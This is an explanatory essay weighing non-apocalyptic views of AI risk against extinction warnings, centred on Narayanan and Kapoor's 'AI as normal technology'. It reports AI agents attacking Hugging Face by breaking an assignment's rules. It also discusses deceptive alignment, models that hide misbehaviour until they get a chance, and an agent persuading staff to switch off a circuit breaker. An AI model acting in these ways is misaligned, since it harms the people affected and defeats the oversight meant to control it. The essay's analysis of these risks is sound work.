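# Living with advanced AI if no catastrophe comes: the case for a non-apocalyptic view of AI risk, and the case against

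## What a non-apocalyptic view of AI risk claims

People who take a non-apocalyptic view of artificial intelligence (AI) risk see AI mainly as a source of serious disruption that humanity will survive. They expect lost jobs, fraud, weakened institutions and growing dependence on machines, and they want to adapt laws, organisations and private lives to these changes. Critics, many of them researchers who study threats to human survival, answer that nobody can take survival for granted and that planning on it makes disaster more likely.

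The disagreement is decades old. Public worry about extinction rose sharply in 2023, then ebbed, and returned in the autumn of 2026. That September, a young researcher resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, with a warning about extinction. The science writer Philip Ball recounts in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the warning set off a political scramble. AI's abilities had also changed quickly that year. In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI could reliably finish coding jobs alone if they would take a programmer about half an hour. By December, the best systems were often finishing jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades.

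### The terms

An AI catastrophe is an event caused by AI that kills a large share of humanity or permanently removes people's control over their future. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, from any source, including asteroids and nuclear war. A war between automated armies that killed half of all people would be an AI catastrophe, but it would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also uses the possibility of recovery to distinguish existential catastrophes from others, and it counts a permanent dystopia as existential alongside extinction.

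"Existential" has a second sense that causes confusion. In *AI Is an Existential Threat*, a 2023 essay in Scientific American, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston argues that people who hand their daily judgements to algorithms will slowly lose the ability to make them. This is a serious claim about what people may lose to AI, but humanity would survive with a poorer way of life, so the loss is not an existential risk in the sense survival researchers use.

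An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little supervision. Misalignment means that an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user without anyone meaning it to. A system that writes a fraudulent email because a criminal asked for one is doing as its user wishes, so the problem there is misuse. For misalignment, take the case that dominated the news in September 2026, which Oliver (2026), in *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?*, mentions: groups of AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face, breaking the rules of an assignment in order to complete it. (Some writers stretch the word further. Bengio and colleagues include conflict with human values or social norms, which makes it harder to say who decides that a system is misaligned.)

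An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that largely determine what the model does. Anyone with enough computing power can run and alter such a model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. This matters for any plan that relies on keeping powerful AI in a few hands. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing*, a post on a forum for AI safety research, observes that companies that publish their weights have kept catching up with the leaders, so the most advanced abilities never stay private for long.

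### A scale of outcomes

The possible harms from AI range from those that have already happened to human extinction. AI caused none of the historical events below, which are included only to give a sense of scale. The figures for the Tokyo attack and the Black Death come from Hendrycks and colleagues, and the COVID-19 figure from the Scientific American essay.

| Level | What it would involve | An event of comparable size |
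|---|---|---|
| Local harm | Voice-cloning scams, biased loan decisions, a single attack with AI help | Tokyo subway gas attack, 1995: 13 dead, 5,800 injured |
| Mass disruption | Mass unemployment, extreme concentration of wealth, long failures of essential services | The global recession that followed the COVID-19 lockdowns |
| Mass death short of catastrophe | An engineered disease or an attack on infrastructure that kills up to some millions | COVID-19: almost 7 million dead |
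| AI catastrophe | The death of a large share of humanity, or permanent loss of human control | The Black Death: 200 million dead, equivalent to 4 billion today |
| Extinction | No survivors | None |

COVID-19 killed fewer than one in a thousand of the people then alive. An AI-caused disaster of that size would therefore fall short of an AI catastrophe, and a person could consistently hold a non-apocalyptic view while predicting such a disaster and the great suffering it would cause.

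Hardly anyone disputes the lowest level of harm, since criminals already use cloned voices and lenders already use biased software. The two sides disagree about how likely anything is beyond the boundary between mass death and AI catastrophe. They also disagree about whether the levels are separate, because some researchers think smaller harms could accumulate until society crosses that boundary.

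Some outcomes are hard to classify as either catastrophe or disruption. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post that sorts bad futures into types, includes a future in which AI, or a small group of unelected people, controls everyone else. Nobody would have to die, and most people might be materially comfortable. This would count as an AI catastrophe if it were permanent, but as a very bad disruption if a later generation could vote or fight its way out. People living through the first years might be unable to tell whether it was permanent.

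### How the extinction warning became prominent

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, raised the worry in 1951. He reasoned that a machine able to think might think better than people do, and that even if people could keep it subservient by cutting its power, they should feel "greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, would set off an "intelligence explosion." Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design one better still. Good concluded that this process would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to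 make.

Good opened his paper by stating that human survival depended on building a superintelligent machine early, and he added in its most famous sentence that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points to both passages, which later writers tend to leave out. Three years before the paper, Good had described a survivable version of the problem, in which obedient machines cause unemployment by their efficiency and overpopulation by eliminating disease. He changed his mind late in life, and wrote in a 1998 biographical note that he now suspected "survival" in his opening line should read "extinction", since international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines.

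Good's argument leaves large gaps. It doesn't establish how fast each round of improvement would go, or explain why a superior machine would harm people. Good was also wrong about timing. He thought the machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, in a sentence reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, addressed that last question in *Superintelligence* (2014). *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) summarises the reasoning that he and later writers developed. As AI systems grow more capable, they become better at pursuing long-term goals without supervision. Resources help with almost any goal, so systems with very different aims would tend to gather them, which would bring those systems into conflict with people who need the same resources. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine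 given the task of making paper clips that destroys everything else in its search for raw material. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, judged it much clearer and more rigorous than earlier work on the subject.

The warning moved beyond academic circles on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, which probably made it easier for people with quite different fears to sign.

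In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that worry about AI risk had peaked in 2023 and 2024, and that many political decisions were now driven more by AI's opportunities than by its risks. He thought this shift was badly timed, because real danger was by then considerably closer.

### Four separate claims

People who reject the extinction warning usually assert several things at once. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are open about doing so: in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of 2025 from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they present their thesis as a description, a prediction and a prescription together. Across the wider debate four claims need separating:

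- a forecast: an AI catastrophe is unlikely;
- a conditional: if no catastrophe comes, these are the troubles people will face;
- a prescription: organise policy and private life for that case;
- a claim about language: talk of apocalypse does harm.

None of them follows from any other.

The forecast leaves open what happens instead of catastrophe. The businessman Stephen Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, denies that extinction is coming and expects "the most magical age in human history". Someone who shared his outlook would have little reason to prepare for mass unemployment, so a person can accept the forecast without accepting the conditional. People can also accept the forecast for opposite reasons. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, Häggström, who fears the worst, includes among the ways out that making AI safe proves much easier than expected and that governments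 impose an effective moratorium. Someone who thought survival likely because of a coming moratorium would draw very different policy conclusions from someone who thought the problem was easy. Grounds for the forecast can also become outdated. The Scientific American essay of 2023 relied partly on AI's inability to plan goals and subgoals, which AI agents now do routinely.

Amodei accepts the conditional without relying on the forecast that no catastrophe will come. He asks his readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appears in a data centre around 2027. Some of his questions about it concern hostility and misuse, but he also asks whether the country might put masses of people out of work or radically concentrate wealth even if it threatened no one's security and traded peacefully. One can study that question while thinking, as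 Amodei does, that misalignment is a real risk and that shrugging it off would be absurd. He calls humanity's odds good, but only if people act decisively and carefully.

Frazier (2026), in *The AI Future*, states the prescription plainly, recommending disciplined, step-by-step governance that respects rights and resists both doom and hype. A writer in Quartz favours the forecast the piece calls the "boring middle", in which AI takes decades to work its way through society, but does not want to plan for that outcome alone, noting that regulators test banks against financial crises that may never come and that cities adopt earthquake codes. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* works out plans for gradual change but concedes that AI could advance very fast and that the plans might then be of little help.

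The claim about language divides even people who agree on the danger. Amodei, who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously, urges his readers to avoid "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk. He considers that belief false and self-fulfilling, and blames sensational voices for a political backlash. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that this narrows the range of acceptable action and targets "anyone who speaks too plainly". Other critics object to apocalyptic language itself. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, sees apocalyptic ideas as feeding hype and the industry's demand for capital, and Ball holds that the real quarrel is with the framing, not with anyone's probabilities.

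The claims are separate, so evidence for one may not support the others. Unemployment figures are relevant to the conditional claim but provide little evidence about the chance of extinction. Proof that frightening headlines make people fatalistic would support the claim about language without affecting the forecast. The prescription needs the most support because it depends on how likely catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and how much preparing for the milder case would reduce readiness for the worse one.

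### The positions

Public debate often reduces at least four positions to two camps. In May 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation staged a debate between an author of *AI as Normal Technology* and Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives within about two years. Kalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, described the stakes as either the future of civilisation or the spread of a technology comparable to electricity.

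Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", argue that it is a general-purpose technology like electricity and that people can and should keep it under control. Critics of extinction warnings argue that the warnings themselves do harm because they serve the industry and draw attention away from present harms. Existential-risk researchers hold that survival depends on what people do now, so a plan that assumes survival may make it less likely. Researchers who study accumulative risk argue that many smaller AI harms can add up and weaken society without a single decisive event.

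## The view that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society profoundly. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay of April 2025, they call it "normal" because they expect it to take effect the way electricity and the internet did, over decades, through products, working habits, firms and laws, with people making the decisions along the way. They think optimists and pessimists both mistakenly treat AI as something like a separate species that will determine its own future. They believe people can stay in control of AI without drastic legislation or scientific breakthroughs.

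The essay contains an argument about speed and an argument about control. The two arguments support each other, because slow change would give institutions time to build controls, but they rest on different evidence.

### Why they expect the change to take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages in what people usually call "AI progress". Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads and organisations, laws and customs change to fit. Narayanan's slides, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, give a software example and a type of measurement for each stage. The table's last column lists the main things that slow each stage.

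| Stage | Example from software | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks, meaning standard tests of ability | Researchers crowding around the same ideas; the cost of computing |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Trials with working professionals | Unreliable performance; knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys of use | The time people need to learn; safety concerns |
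| Diffusion | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms; changing laws and norms |

The limits on invention matter least to the argument. One such limit is that researchers herd around popular ideas, which led them to neglect neural networks for decades. But Narayanan and Kapoor think their conclusion would hold even if invention became arbitrarily fast, because AI's benefits and harms come mainly from its use, and the stages after invention have their own limits.

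Innovation is slower where mistakes have serious consequences and nobody can simulate the task well. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data for improving the software. This took more than two decades, because companies could not safely increase the amount of driving as quickly as a computer can increase the number of games it plays. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so AI developers may have to repeat the learning in each sector and sometimes in each firm. Some of the most valuable new knowledge, for instance in medicine or economic policy, requires experiments on people, which societies will not allow developers to scale up at will.

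The 2025 essay's argument about adoption relies on the difference between trying a tool and working with it. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Those figures are more than two years old, and current ones are needed to support the argument. The distinction still holds, because even when a company releases a product to everyone overnight, people need time to change how they work and to learn what the product gets wrong.

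Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the expectation of sudden change to benchmarks, which measure invention but which people read as if they also measured product development and adoption. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. The exam rewards recall of legal knowledge, which language models are good at, but barely tests the work of preparing a case, which has no single correct answer. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in other professions, where tasks that are easier to score tend to be less like the daily work.

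### Factories and hospitals

The essay's main historical example is the electric factory, which it takes from the economic historian Paul David. Nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central generating station and the time when electricity's gains showed up in productivity statistics. Narayanan (2026) explained this delay in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July. A steam-powered factory had one massive engine, and gears and belts carried its power through the building. Owners at first gained little from electricity because they replaced the engine with an electric generator and left everything else as it was. But electricity could bring power to any spot on the floor, so owners could arrange machines around the order of production instead of around the engine. To do this, they had to redesign their factories and change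 how they trained, hired and supervised workers, and each industry had to find out by experiment what worked.

Narayanan applies the example of electric motors in factories to the common claim that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for human workers. He expects drop-in use to disappoint again and the large gains to come once people have reorganised work around AI, which he thinks will take a couple of decades. The analogy is limited because AI, unlike an electric motor, can help people plan a reorganisation and carry out parts of it. How much time that saves depends on whether the delay comes from working out what to do or from getting people to agree to it.

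Narayanan and Kapoor believe the speed limits on AI adoption are strongest for high-stakes decisions, such as those in the hospital case. Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

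One cause was that the training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors use antibiotics to treat sepsis, so a prescription in old records strongly suggested that the patient had it, and the tool learned to rely on this. In practice, the tool was supposed to raise the alarm before any doctor had acted, when there was no prescription yet. The more complex a model is and the more kinds of data it takes in, the harder it is for testers to find an error like this. In an earlier survey, Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, in areas such as criminal sentencing and child protection. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old, and Narayanan and Kapoor think such difficulties help explain why.

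The sepsis tool only partly supports their claim. It shows that a system can pass its tests and fail in use, which is a good reason for hospitals to go slowly. But the 2021 study that exposed the failure described the tool in its title as "widely implemented", so many hospitals had not gone slowly. Caution in high-stakes settings is evidently not automatic. Narayanan and Kapoor credit much of it to regulators, such as the American agency that oversees medical devices, and they want new rules wherever AI enters another high-stakes field. Their model is the response to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators then introduced automatic halts on trading.

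### Capability and power

Slow diffusion would give people more time, but it would not by itself keep a very capable system under control. The second half of the argument begins with "intelligence", a word central to the warnings of I. J. Good and Nick Bostrom. Narayanan and Kapoor find it too vague to reason with, so they use "capability" for what a system can do and "power" for the ability to change one's environment. Human power has grown enormously since prehistoric times, and they attribute this to knowledge and tools, since human biology has changed little. They argue that AI is another such tool, so the fair comparison is between an AI system acting alone and people who have AI to help them.

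Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared sequence in three steps: AI becomes more capable, its capability brings it power, and its power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely, which leaves the second and third steps as the places to intervene. People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, mostly doubt that anyone could keep such a system from gaining power, so they focus on alignment, the attempt to build systems that would use power as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor expect little from alignment as a main defence and propose instead to stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

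Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about alignment come largely from misuse. For example, a criminal trying to trick an employee into revealing a password could have a model gather public information about the employee and then write a persuasive email. Neither request is harmful in itself, and a model cannot determine whether the email is for marketing or fraud. The main protection therefore has to come from spam filters, browser warnings and staff training. This convincingly explains why a well-behaved model can still help a criminal, but it is less relevant to a model that is itself the source of the trouble. For that case, they rely on the claim that defences built against human attackers will also hold against misaligned AI, which is part of their wider preference for resilience over nonproliferation.

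The plan also requires companies and governments to withhold power from AI when handing it over might be profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market pressure to provide most of this restraint, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and they want regulation to provide the rest. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, led the industry. Cruise moved more aggressively and lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. This example covers a handful of companies in an industry where a crash is visible and easy to blame on someone. They acknowledge that social media went differently. Its harms were hard to trace to any product, companies neglected safety, and regulators were slow. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. They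 also concede that a company might become so large that its failure would do catastrophic damage before market pressure could take effect.

In *What will be left for us to work on?* Narayanan also gave a moral reason for keeping AI from power. Some safety researchers imagine a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people, and ask whether those systems would be aligned. Narayanan answered that such a future would already be dystopian, however well the systems behaved, because of what it would do to human dignity and democratic government. He said that preventing it would take policy, politics and a lot of hard work. The claim that people will keep AI from power is therefore partly a forecast and partly a political goal, which could be right even if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

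### Control without approving every action

Debate about controlling AI tends to swing between two arrangements that Narayanan and Kapoor consider extreme. Either a person approves every action, or people trust the model to make safety decisions itself. Constant approval throws away most of the benefit of automation. The person ends up as a rubber stamp, or the firm loses business to a less careful rival. Between these arrangements they list many others, most of them borrowed from older fields of engineering:

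- Auditors assess how well a system meets its stated goals, before release and at intervals afterwards.
- Monitoring tracks a system while it runs, so that a person can step in when its behaviour departs from what the operator expects.
- Fail-safes return a system to a safe state when it malfunctions, and circuit breakers halt it when it crosses a preset threshold.
- Under the rule of "least privilege", which comes from computer security, a system gets only the access that its task requires.
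- Designers make consequential actions reversible, so that people can undo them.

A company could combine these safeguards for an AI agent that pays its bills. It could let the agent pay existing suppliers but not add new ones, hold each payment for a day so that staff could cancel it, and cut the agent off if a day's total went over a limit. No one would have to approve each payment or know whether the agent's aims were good. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention newer ideas from AI safety research, such as systems that refer uncertain decisions to a person, and simple, reliable AI that oversees more capable but less reliable AI.

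It is less clear whether such controls would hold against a much more capable system. A circuit breaker is useless if the agent can persuade an employee to switch it off. Narayanan and Kapoor call the control problem much more tractable if AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance, and especially if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. Their argument about control therefore depends on an empirical claim about how far AI will be able to influence people, which they turned into a prediction.

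### Why they call catastrophic misalignment speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor describe catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that we don't know whether the risk is real, and that further evidence could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it was not, but there were gaps in their measurements, and further observations settled the matter. If an analyst put the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, that figure would mostly reflect the unpredictability of events, which more observation would do little to remove.

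A risk is speculative, in their sense, when people do not know whether the true risk is zero but could find out through research. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk, while nuclear war is not. A speculative risk can be of any size and may even turn out to be a certainty, so it should be investigated. Astronomers were right to keep tracking YR4.

The asteroid comparison is open to challenge. YR4's course did not depend on anyone's choices, so it was already fixed before astronomers worked it out. Whether misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe depends partly on which systems companies build and how much authority people give them. People have yet to make those choices, just as they have yet to make the choices that might lead to a nuclear war. Research can test whether particular kinds of system are dangerous, but may not be able to determine the overall risk in advance.

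Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to think the true risk may be zero. They argue that a system like Bostrom's paper-clip machine would have to perform well on smaller tasks before anyone gave it real authority. A robot told to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 behaved rather like that robot. The incident is consistent with the argument, which allows for such failures so long as people respond to them, but it shows that developers may discover the fault only after a system has reached other people's computers.

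A system that behaved well in small tasks while waiting for an opportunity to misbehave would get past this filter. Safety researchers call this problem deceptive alignment, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models had already shown some deceptive behaviour by 2025. They regard it as an important but ordinary engineering problem. They argue that developers have a large advantage because they can examine a model's internal workings, which the model cannot hide, and that better AI also improves the detection of deception. People who expect superintelligence reply that a sufficiently capable system would defeat any such inspection. This is part of the earlier disagreement about how far AI can surpass people who use AI.

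### The 2025 restatement and its limits

The essay drew far more attention than Narayanan and Kapoor expected, and many readers took "normal" to mean that there was nothing to worry about. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) replied that normal means neither mundane nor predictable. Cars and social media were normal technologies, and both had effects that nobody foresaw. They wrote that most observers had failed to anticipate that flattering chatbots would feed some users' delusions, while many had predicted AI manipulation of elections that had not happened. They admitted that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title, except that it would not have signalled their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence.

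Narayanan and Kapoor then reduced the thesis to the claim that a long causal chain separates a gain in AI capability from its impact on society. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so individuals, firms and governments can intervene at many points. Many of the limits on an AI system's power come from laws, institutions and the physical world, and the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore uneasy when the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 model in 2025 won them converts. They had never predicted that capabilities would stall, and they added that a breakthrough should not lose them support either.

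They called this core a very weak claim, almost a tautology to those who share it. Nearly everyone can agree that deployment comes between invention and impact, but a claim that weak supports only limited conclusions. The striking conclusions are that transformation will take decades and that people can control AI without first solving alignment. Both require the outside limits to be strong and lasting, which the causal chain alone does not establish. The two conclusions also need separate support. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* allows readers to accept the economic argument and doubt the one about safety, and reports that the economic one had resonated more, particularly with people in charge of AI strategy in various industries.

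The essay excludes military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. This is a large omission in an argument about catastrophe, because armed forces are not subject to market discipline and may have strong reasons to let machines act quickly and with authority. The essay also limits how far ahead it looks. It describes a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor write "We do not know" about what comes afterwards. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have foreseen computers.

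"AI as Normal Technology" describes what Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider the median outcome. They give no probabilities for it or any alternative because they distrust such estimates about AI. A researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% could agree with them about the median and still want very different policies.

### The 2026 version

By the time of the Seoul keynote, the possibility of recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's "intelligence explosion", had become central to the argument. The 2025 essay had discussed it only briefly. The September restatement conceded in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved self-improvement. In July 2026 Narayanan said at the outset that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, makes AI's future effects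 differ from its past ones.

Narayanan gave several reasons for not worrying about AI self-improvement. People use the term both for automated trial and error, which has existed for years, and for replacing the combined creativity of hundreds of thousands of AI researchers. They also assume that self-improvement would quickly lead to AI that thinks like a human, AI that transforms the economy and superintelligence. Narayanan considers these separate developments, none of which implies another. Even a brilliant system would have to wait for clinical trials, which often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years, and no system will ever forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, because small disturbances grow too fast. He believes existing models are already good enough to transform the economy, but over a couple of decades, as people adapt laws, firms and working practices, so no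 event in a laboratory would put everyone out of work at once.

In the keynote, Narayanan also presented new evidence about reliability. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. They measured whether an AI agent gives the same result each time, copes with small changes in its surroundings, can tell when it has failed, and avoids failures that nobody can repair. An agent that is 70% accurate might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, so that a firm can safely give it those tasks, or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task. Ordinary benchmarks give both the same score. Accuracy rose dramatically over the period, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. Narayanan concluded that, for now, an agent can be general-purpose, fully automated or trusted with high stakes, but only two of the three at once.

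Narayanan said in the keynote that he expected near-term self-improvement to help mainly with tasks whose results are easy to verify. He thought AI was nowhere close to making the sudden connections between distant fields that mark great human discoveries. Later that year, AI proved theorems that had long gone unproven. This fits his expectation about verifiable tasks, since proofs are among the easiest results to verify, but it makes his low estimate of AI's creativity harder to defend.

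In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced STABL, a research organisation to develop the approach, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they count alignment as one part of a broad set of defences. They also plan to measure self-improvement. In their first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve, which would give early warning if the condition Narayanan attached to the framework were about to fail.

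### What they predict

The essay makes some predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor predict, for example, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams with simple automated tools. They argue that elections involve so much chance that good forecasters are already close to the best possible accuracy, so extra computation would add little. In chess, by contrast, a computer's speed lets it search far more positions than a person can.

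They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest. Acting against one's own interest is the essential condition, and they criticise one set of experiments in which participants only said whether they believed a claim, or gave up a £20 bonus to charity, which many people do willingly. A fair test would involve a real sacrifice that the person had good reason to refuse.

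They predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do, and that market forces will drive this change more than regulation. They compare it to industrialisation, which turned much manual labour into the supervision of machines. Long-distance truck drivers already spend much of their time inspecting vehicles, looking after freight, and handling customers and paperwork, and those duties will be harder to automate than motorway driving. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan compared the future office worker to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting.

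The predictions are clearer than most in this debate, but they leave room for argument. None has a deadline, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they do not know how much allowance to make for familiar human weaknesses, such as a persuader's limited patience. The results could also depend on whether people have only simple tools or the same AI to help them, since advances in AI can improve both sides of the comparison, as Narayanan and Kapoor note in their restatement.

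## The view that talk of extinction does harm of its own

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the extinction warning mainly as a poor forecast. Other critics object to the warning itself, arguing that it distracts from present harms, serves the AI industry and leaves the public feeling helpless. Some safety researchers also worry that AI systems may learn bad behaviour from the many stories about hostile AI in their training data.

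### Attention to present harms

The distraction charge became prominent in March 2023. That month, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter urging companies to stop training the most powerful AI systems for six months (Goudarzi, 2023). The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four disowned the letter within days. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of its recommendations, such as ways to tell synthetic media from real, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. A summary of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying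 automated systems". In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), made the case at more length in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. They accuse company laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to steer regulators towards imaginary dangers. Part of their argument is hard to maintain now that AI can prove new theorems. They dismissed the idea of all-powerful machines partly because they thought language models could not reason, and they compared chatbots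 to the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers to any question. Their list of harms has held up better, because a wrongful arrest does the same damage however capable the software behind it is.

Branko Marcetic makes the charge with recent examples in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). His main example comes from a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot falsely described the cargo as including components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, and aircraft had taken off when officials discovered the error and cancelled the operation. Marcetic also says misplaced trust in Maven, an AI tool for choosing military targets, contributed to the killing of scores of Iranian schoolgirls. He cites press reports that staff had cut hours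 of work to a few minutes and assumed the tool would catch any mistakes.

Marcetic doesn't dismiss the danger of a future superintelligence, but he complains that people fixed on it forget how much damage flawed AI does when organisations rush to use it. His own example, the ship incident, makes it harder to separate present harms from extinction. It alarms him so much because a war between the United States and China could turn nuclear. A rule against acting on unchecked AI reports would presumably please people on both sides.

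Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in the magazine Noema in 2023 that worry about extinction can crowd out other concerns about AI. Governments pass only so many laws a year, funders have limited budgets, and researchers can't study everything. Rules written with superintelligence in mind may also get in the way of other aims. Limits on open-weight models, for example, might help prevent a rogue system from emerging, but they could also make it harder to keep AI companies transparent or stop monopolies from forming. They support some research on extinction risk but object to making it a global priority, because they think that would take money and attention from problems that researchers have already documented.

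The journal Nature made a similar argument in a 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such talk distracts the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group saw five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups saw headlines about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The second and third experiments also asked how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would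 be.

The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how they affected ratings of immediate harms. Those ratings would fall if the headlines distracted people from such harms. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Because that many tests will produce some positive results by chance, they also report significance after correcting for the number of tests.

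| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

The drop of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Most of the other changes were slight increases, which may mean that reading about one danger made people a little more worried about AI in general. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, even when they had just seen the extinction headlines.

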